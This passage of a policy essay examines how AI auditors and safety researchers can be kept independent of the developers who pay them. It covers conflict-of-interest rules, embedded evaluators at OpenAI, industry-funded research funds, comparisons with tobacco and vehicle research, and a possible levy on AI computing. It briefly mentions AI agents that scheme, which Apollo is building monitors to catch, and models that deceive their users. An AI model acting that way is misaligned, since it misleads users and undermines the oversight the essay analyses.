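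Outsiders often can't find out the terms on which developers hire evaluators. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each evaluator and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Sometimes developers don't name the evaluator. OpenAI, however, has published excerpts from the agreements it uses for tests before a model's release.

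An outside investigation is easiest to get when an attack has already hurt another company, because the victim knows about it and a developer that kept outsiders away would look as if it had something to hide. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw before it harms anyone faces no such pressure to bring in investigators. Voluntary investigations are therefore a poor substitute for regular audits.

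### What an independent auditor would need

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out detailed rules for making auditors independent. Its lead author is Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, and his many co-authors include people at METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI systems. Some of them could gain if developers had to buy more audits, though several of the proposed rules would make it harder for auditors to earn money.

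Under the rules, an auditor's pay must not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues say this is not enough, because an auditor may still fear losing future work or access after a critical report. They therefore want auditing firms not to rely heavily on any one client. In other fields, a client usually becomes a concern when it supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees.

A limit like this would be hard to meet in AI. A firm that audited only five leading developers, all paying equal fees, would get 20 percent of its income from each. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15 percent. A firm that charged one developer $1 million would need total fees of about $6.7 million to meet the 15 percent limit and $10 million to meet the 10 percent limit. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, though firms could also stay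 under a low one by working for smaller AI companies or selling other services.

The limit would protect an auditor from one angry client, but not from an industry whose members all prefer lenient auditors. An auditor with seven clients might lose all of them as readily as one if it became known for delaying releases.

Other rules deal with personal interests. The lead auditor could not own shares in the company being audited, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose any they held. People moving between a developer and an auditing firm, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period. The firm would also have to keep auditing separate from consulting, since a firm that had advised a developer on its safeguards would later be judging its own advice.

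Strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude too many of the few people who understand these systems. Many experts own shares in AI companies, and some cannot sell them quickly because the companies are private. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of a developer work on a narrow technical part of an audit, as long as they did not lead the audit. This seems a reasonable compromise, although former employees could still write most of a report that the lead auditor signs.

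The paper describes four levels of audit assurance, with stricter rules at higher levels. At the lowest, auditors work for a few weeks and take most of what the company tells them on trust. Audits at the second level take months, and auditors must have cooling-off periods, several sources of income and public terms of engagement. These audits could catch careless safety work or selective reporting of test results, but probably not a sophisticated fraud. At the third level, where auditors could uncover most deliberate concealment, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

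Brundage and colleagues accept developer payment only for audits that largely assume the developer is honest. That assumption may be reasonable for a routine check, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a company has hidden a dangerous model. The third level was not yet practical when they wrote in January 2026.

They wanted the field to make progress by the end of the year on other ways of paying. They also proposed a body to inspect the auditors, roughly as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The United States created a similar body for company accounts after the Enron scandal. But accounting reform also shows how firmly companies keep control over choosing their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the SEC testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the United States did not adopt the idea.

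### Who will choose the auditors

In September 2026, Amodei called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a developer and watch its decisions as it made them. He committed Anthropic to the idea, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator could notice a problem months before an auditor who arrived just ahead of a release. But even if a foundation paid the evaluators' salaries, a developer that admitted them voluntarily could still decide whom to admit and when to ask them to leave, unless it gave those powers to someone else.

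Evaluators who share an office with the people they judge may also come to adopt their views. Some psychologists and economists have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat experiment gives some reason to doubt that the effect is so strong, because auditors became much more honest when their incentives changed. However, they visited each factory for only about three days a year, so they would have had little time to form relationships with the people there.

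The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on more conventional auditors. Each company that signed it in September agreed to have an internal team monitor its safety controls, an external auditor check them, and an independent committee of its board oversee both. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord is not legally binding, names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for their tests. The companies can choose their own auditors, who do not need a government licence.

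The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, considers this freedom an advantage. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, it argues that the accord avoids the usual problems of government licensing and that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company for breaking its public promises. The threat of punishment would help if a company hired no auditor, but not much if it hired a lenient one, because the company would have kept its promise.

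On 3 December 2026, the six companies met officials and agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, and their board committees will aim to meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). With only four weeks to find an auditor, many companies will probably turn to people they already know. Brundage and colleagues had also hoped to see progress by the end of 2026 in moving away from developers paying their own auditors.

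When Tam reviewed the law in autumn 2026, in *United States*, Congress was considering bills that would require independent audits but had not passed them. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Developers there will not be able to cancel audits that become inconvenient, which they could do under the accord. But Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, and auditors still falsified their readings. If developers in Illinois hire and pay their own auditors, the law will need something like Gujarat's repeat checks to stop them from seeking out lenient ones.

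The Long-Term Stock Exchange has suggested using the stock market instead. According to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026), on 1 December it asked the SEC to approve standards that would require companies to have their AI safeguards independently examined every year and to report publicly on them. An exchange's standards normally apply only to companies that list their shares on it. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq, so the requirement probably wouldn't apply to it unless the Nasdaq adopted a similar one.

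## Funding arrangements that limit the donor's control

A developer that pays for research does not have to run it. It can leave the choice of projects to independent reviewers, or commit its money for years ahead, just as the factories in the Gujarat experiment had to accept auditors they had not chosen. Five questions help to work out how much control a donor keeps:

- Who sets the amount?
- Who picks the projects?
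- Who controls publication?
- Who grants model access?
- Can the donor stop paying?

A donor that gives up four of these powers can still influence researchers through the fifth. For example, university scientists who choose their own subjects and publish what they like may worry about offending a developer that decides each year whether to renew their grant.

### Company fellowships

Developers keep most of the control when they run a programme themselves. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship offers outside researchers a stipend, technical support and access to its models from September 2026 to February 2027, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*. OpenAI decides how much to spend, which subjects have priority and which models the fellows can use, and it does not have to run the programme again. Anthropic has a similar programme, and Google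 places student researchers in its own teams for several months.

Even a fellow who can publish freely has only four months for experiments if learning the company's tools takes one month and writing a paper takes another. Many fellows will also need a job when the stipend ends, and the company whose models they studied is an obvious employer. Campus Technology reports that fellows typically have no authority over product releases, and that OpenAI gave no details of how it would use their findings.

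Fellowships are a poor way to learn something that the developer would rather not know, but they make more sense as training. The field has too few people who can supervise research, and six months of work with experienced staff could help train more.

### A fund that lost its outside administrator

A developer has less control when it pays into a fund alongside other donors. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, and in October 2023 they helped set up the AI Safety Fund. The fund has received more than $10 million from the four companies and from philanthropists, including Schmidt Sciences and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close, and the companies' own association has managed the fund since then, according to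 Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

In December 2025 the fund named 11 grantees, who would share more than $5 million, an average of about $460,000 each. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says they were chosen from over 100 proposals. One grantee, Apollo Research, will build monitors to catch AI agents that scheme, and its findings could embarrass any of the donors. But the fund requested these proposals in late 2024, when Meridian still ran it, so the grants are poor evidence of how the Forum will choose subjects on its own.

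Judging by their titles, about three of the 11 projects study how to keep AI agents under control. Most of the others deal with misuse of AI in biology or cyberattacks. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that deal with urgent bottlenecks. Such projects may be valuable, but whoever decides which bottlenecks are urgent largely determines which research gets funded.

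When the donors set up the fund, they could have prevented this change of control with one rule naming a university or a foundation to take over if Meridian closed and barring any association of donors from doing so.

### The Alignment Project

OpenAI has less say over The Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute runs. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), and the institute also lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Canadian and Australian public bodies, and several philanthropies as supporters. OpenAI says its money did not influence the selection process and only paid for more of the proposals that had already passed review.

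Giving money after reviewers have ranked the proposals limits a donor's control more than a promise not to interfere does. Suppose reviewers have ranked 80 proposals and can afford to fund 50, and a new donor then pays for the next 12 on the list, whatever they are about. The donor might dislike some of those 12, but it arrived too late to affect what people proposed or how reviewers ranked it. This protection weakens in later rounds, because applicants know that the donor may give again and can guess what it would like.

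OpenAI still chose the amount, and it can decline to give more. The institute also tells potential recruits that its staff have "priority access to top models", which only the developers can provide. A developer angry about a grant could therefore pressure the institute by threatening to withdraw that access, without touching the fund. There is no sign that any developer has done so, but a fund's administrator would be harder to pressure if it needed nothing else from the donors.

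Developers have accepted similar terms for work on other subjects. In October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, an American funder of mathematics and basic science, committed $15 million in money and resources to help mathematicians understand AI-generated results. OpenAI contributed $5 million. Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026) reports that the foundation will distribute the money, partly through an open call for proposals.

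A month later OpenAI gave $2 million for research on AI and children. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, the researchers keep control of their conclusions, and the programme will publish negative and inconclusive results. Alignment research would gain a lot from the same publication rule, because every developer needs to know when a safety method fails.

### Gifts of shares

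A gift of shares can supply far more money than grants of this size, but it may leave the money under the company's control. On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which it would commit 5 percent of its shares if its stockholders approved. When the shares began trading a month later, 5 percent of the company was worth about $100 billion at the opening price, or about $75 billion at the offering price.

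Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2 percent of the shares for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion and the company's value rose to $1.5 trillion, the fund's stake could grow from 5 percent, worth $50 billion, to 7 percent, worth $105 billion. But the board could also add nothing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported that Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline and would give details of the fund's governance in the coming months.

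Anthropic will own the fund outright through a limited liability company, which The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund* contrasts with a non-profit. Unlike a founder who gives shares to an independent foundation, Anthropic would keep control of them. As the fund's only owner, it could replace the managers or change the fund's purposes unless it binds itself not to. Anthropic says the structure lets it switch between forms of giving. That flexibility is an advantage if the fund is to make payments directly to people who lose their jobs, but it is a risk for researchers who want to criticise Anthropic.

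The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, is a partial check on Anthropic's managers. Its trustees, who should have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They could therefore replace directors who used the fund to punish critics. But that would be a drastic response to one cancelled grant, and a researcher could not count on it.

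Anthropic has not set aside any part of the fund for coexistence research. It says it keeps safety and interpretability research inside the company because such work has for-profit value as well as public benefit. By that reasoning, safety research with no commercial value would belong in the fund, but the example Anthropic gives is AI's effect on jobs, which it had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing. Some of that money will pay for coexistence research on unemployment, but none of it is for research on how to control a superintelligent system.

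OpenAI does not own the fund behind the OpenAI Foundation's grants, though most of the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's shares. *Resilience in the age of AI* (Zaremba) says the foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Only model safety deals directly with keeping people in control of AI, and the foundation has not said how much of the money will go to that area.

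If the four areas received equal shares, model safety would get about $32.5 million, slightly less than the Alignment Project's first round. A tenth of the total would be $13 million. In either case, some of the money would pay for oversight, because Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate models as well as advances in alignment research.

The OpenAI Foundation has been more specific about its other causes. In April 2026 it announced $100 million for the life sciences, starting with Alzheimer's disease. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) names 163 American community nonprofits that will share $50 million.

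| Commitment | Amount | Part for coexistence research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic's shares | None announced |
| Anthropic's work on jobs | $200 million | Some, on unemployment |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Over $130 million | Model safety is one of four areas, with no published amount |
| OpenAI Foundation, first life sciences grants | $100 million | None |
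| OpenAI Foundation, health datasets | Over $125 million | None |
| OpenAI Foundation, community nonprofits in 2026 | $50 million | None |

The foundation's $1 billion a year and the value of Anthropic's shares should not count as money for learning to live with superintelligent AI, though these other causes may well deserve it. The community grants are a useful model because recipients can decide how to use them. The foundation could fund safety laboratories on the same terms.

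### Vehicle makers and tobacco companies

Other industries have paid for research on the harm their products do, and the outcomes have varied widely. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has studied air pollution since 1980. It gets about half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates exhaust fumes, and the other half from vehicle and engine makers. One committee of scientists chooses the studies. Another, whose members had no part in choosing them, reviews the results. The institute publishes the results, whatever they are, alongside the review and takes no position on policy.

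Vehicle makers were paying half the core costs of the Health Effects Institute when it faced its best-known test. A 1993 Harvard study of six American cities had found that people died sooner in places with more fine particles in the air. When the EPA used the study to justify stricter limits, industry groups attacked it and demanded the underlying data. Harvard gave the institute access to the confidential records, and a new team reanalysed them along with data from a larger American Cancer Society study. In 2000 the institute reported that the original findings largely held up, which supported stricter regulation.

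American cigarette makers set up a research council in 1954, soon after experiments showed that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice, and later renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research. Abdalla and Abdalla compare it with technology companies' research funding. The council appeared to limit its donors' control, since it had a board of scientific advisers and gave grants to researchers at respected universities. But in 2006 the federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had used it to prolong a false controversy over whether smoking caused disease.

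The Council for Tobacco Research, which cigarette makers funded, spent much of its money on general cancer research that could not settle whether smoking causes the disease. The companies' lawyers also picked "special projects" that did not need the scientific advisers' approval, and some of these produced witnesses for lawsuits. Freddy Homburger, who had found cancer in hamsters exposed to smoke, testified that the council had pressed him to stop calling it cancer and had threatened to end his funding. Cigarette makers agreed to close the council as part of legal settlements in 1998.

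Several features of the institute could explain why the two bodies turned out so differently. The EPA paid half of the institute's funding and wanted the answers. If vehicle makers had withdrawn after a bad result, the EPA would still have been paying its half and would have known why they left. Every study at the institute also went through its scientific committee, whereas the tobacco lawyers could bypass their own body's committee. The institute had to publish everything, so no researcher had to risk a grant by insisting on publication. It also worked on questions that a regulator had to answer, which made it harder to spend the money on subjects harmless to the industry.

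The rules may not deserve all the credit, because the two industries also had different interests. A vehicle maker could respond to unfavorable findings by fitting a filter and keep selling vehicles, but a cigarette maker had no safe cigarette to sell. AI developers are in both positions. They can retrain a model that deceives its users, so they may tolerate research that finds such flaws. A finding that nobody knows how to make superintelligent AI safe enough to sell would threaten their plans far more, so a fund would need its strictest rules for research that could lead to that finding.

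An AI fund could easily copy most of the institute's rules, but finding a second funder alongside the AI companies would be harder. The Alignment Project is backed by several governments. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it lacks the kind of power over AI developers that the EPA has over vehicle makers.

### Britain's gambling levy

Vehicle makers could have stopped paying the institute, even if it would have looked bad. Britain has gone further with gambling companies. For years their licences required them to give something towards research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm, but no rule set the amount, and some gave as little as £1. The Gambling Act 2005 let the government replace these contributions with a levy, which companies began paying in April 2025.

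Britain's gambling levy takes between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of the money a company keeps after paying out winnings, and online casinos and bookmakers pay the highest rate. Research gets 20 percent of the proceeds, through UK Research and Innovation, the public body that funds much of the research in British universities. An online casino that keeps £200 million in a year pays £2.2 million, of which £440,000 goes to research. The casino owes the same amount whatever the research finds, and it could lose its licence if it refused to pay.

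Compulsory funding has not removed every source of influence. Gambling companies still hold the records of who bets, how often and how much, so researchers may need their cooperation. The government also taxes gambling, which gives it its own interest in the industry's success.

| Arrangement | Who sets the amount | Who picks projects | Who controls publication | Who grants access to models or data | Can the donor stop paying? |
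|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company fellowships | The developer | The developer | Depends on the contract | The developer | Yes |
| AI Safety Fund | Each donor | The fund, now under the companies' association | Depends on the contract | Each developer | Yes |
| The Alignment Project | Each donor | The British institute and its reviewers | Depends on the contract | Each developer | Yes |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | Anthropic's own company, under rules it has yet to publish | Depends on the contract | Anthropic, for its own models | Yes, unless it binds itself |
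| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation | The foundation | Depends on the contract | OpenAI, for its own models | Yes |
| Health Effects Institute | The EPA and vehicle makers | Independent scientists | The institute, which publishes all results | Whoever holds the data | Yes, but the other side could go on paying |
| Council for Tobacco Research | Tobacco companies | Scientific advisers or company lawyers | Often the researchers, but under pressure | Whoever holds the data | Yes |
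| Gambling levy | The government | A public research funder | Usually the researchers | Often gambling companies | No |

Every AI arrangement in the table lets the developer decide how long to keep paying and who has access to its models. A levy would take away the developer's choice over how long to pay. It would also stop a firm from leaving the others to pay, as one does in the four-firm example.

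### What a levy on AI would raise

By the Financial Times' count, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest roughly $725 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres and chips. A levy of 0.1 percent would raise:

$725 billion × 0.001 = $725 million

This is about twenty times the £27 million ($36 million) that the Alignment Project awarded in its first round. It would fund about 1,200 grants a year at that round's average size. The companies would give up one dollar of every thousand they had planned to invest. Britain charges online casinos a much higher rate on the money they keep from gamblers.

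The field could not spend $725 million well in the first year, because it has too few supervisors and grant-makers. The fund could save some of the money and base each year's budget on its average receipts over the past five years. If the four companies halved their investment for one year, receipts would fall to about $363 million, but the five-year average would fall by only 10 percent. This would reduce the main danger of tying researchers' budget to the industry's growth, which is that it gives them a reason to fear a slowdown in AI.

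Investment is easy to measure, but it is a poor basis for charging the companies that build the strongest models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, so a levy on what companies build or buy would mostly miss them. Anthropic would owe nothing on its deal to rent computing from xAI, for example, while Amazon would owe the levy on new warehouses unless the law separated them from data centres. A company could also reduce its levy by leasing chips from a firm the levy didn't cover instead of buying them.

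Both developers would have to pay a levy on revenue. At 0.1 percent, Anthropic would have paid about $33 million on its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. But large companies can hide AI revenue inside other products. If Google sold its chatbot and online storage together for $20 a month, it could claim that $18 was for storage and pay the levy on only $2. Google also uses AI in its search engine, which earns money from advertising. A laboratory that planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent system would pay nothing while doing the most dangerous work.

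Training compute, the computing a company uses to create its models, is closest to the risk that worries Hinton. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on all its computing in 2026. If 40 percent of that went to training, a 0.1 percent levy would raise $20 million from the company. A developer could avoid part of the levy by having an existing model write practice material for the next one. If training the new model took 60 million chip-hours and producing the practice material took another 40 million, a law that counted only training would leave 40 percent of the computing untaxed. A developer could also train its models in a country without a levy.

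| Base | What 0.1 percent would raise | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $725 million from four companies | Rent or lease the chips |
| Revenue | $33 million from Anthropic for nine months of 2026 | Sell AI as part of another product |
| Training compute | $20 million from OpenAI, if training takes 40% of its computing budget | Call the work something other than training, or do it abroad |

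The best base for a levy may be everything a company spends on AI computing, whether it buys the chips or rents them. Developers need computing to build stronger models, and when they rent it, a government can check their accounts against the provider's. The law would have to let providers deduct any amount on which their customers had already paid the levy, so that the same chips did not count twice. The levy would also apply to safety experiments, but at 0.1 percent it would add only $10,000 to the cost of a $10 million experiment.

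Under a levy, the government sets the amount and companies cannot stop paying, but the levy does not determine who picks the projects. Developers could still press legislators for seats on the committee that spends the money, and the tobacco council's record is a reason to keep them off it.

### Terms for access to models

Even $725 million a year would leave some research impossible, because a developer can refuse to share versions of a model saved during training or to let outsiders study an unreleased model.

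OpenAI's embedded assessments illustrate how much a developer can control through access alone. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards. These assessments are mostly oversight, but researchers working inside a developer would need many of the same terms. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and saved versions of models.

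Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing. OpenAI still has to approve each member of Transluce's team, decides whether to grant any further access they request, and may ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that the group cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found something alarming in one of those models, it would have to keep it from the public, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would see the full report.

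Altman had promised outsiders access like an employee's. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the criticism.

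thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that the work is happening at all, since nobody forced OpenAI to choose credible assessors. That is fair. It is also why researchers need protection from retaliation, because a company that grants access voluntarily can refuse it next time.

The most important protection would be a fixed term. If a fund gives a university team two years of access to a developer's models, and the team publishes an embarrassing flaw in the eighth month, the developer should have to continue the access for the other sixteen months unless an outside arbitrator finds that the team broke a security rule. The fund, not the developer, should decide on renewal. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the foundation's committee, but an arbitrator with no connection to OpenAI would be better placed to rule against the company.

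The developer should also have to give reasons for rejecting a researcher, and the only valid reasons should be security risks and conflicts of interest. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for both, as well as for confidentiality. Without such a limit, a developer could use its right of approval to reject its critics.

Under a useful rule that Apollo negotiated, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information before publication, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could use. But without a deadline, the company could delay a report until the model was out of date. A research contract could prevent this by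 limiting the delay to thirty days unless the arbitrator agreed to extend it.

Employees who help outside researchers need protection too. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration, and that all three say the new terms make it easy for the company to hide things. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be afraid to answer an outsider's questions. A contract could list the subjects employees may discuss and bar the company from punishing them for discussing those subjects.

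A developer could still retaliate quietly by answering emails slowly or leaving out documents. According to Mother Jones, METR has proposed that outside investigators ideally have access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. That standard would make some of this retaliation visible. If employees got a new version of a model within two days and the outside team waited six weeks, the team could publish the difference. Transluce already plans to report which of its requests OpenAI declined.

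Outside researchers need time as much as they need documents. The outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. With six months, they could have checked far more of the records themselves.

A law could make such terms compulsory. The European Union's Digital Services Act already lets national regulators decide which researchers can study certain data from the largest online platforms. The platforms can object on grounds such as security or trade secrets, but the regulator rules on the objection. Under a similar law for AI, a developer that disliked a team's last paper could not turn down the team's next application.
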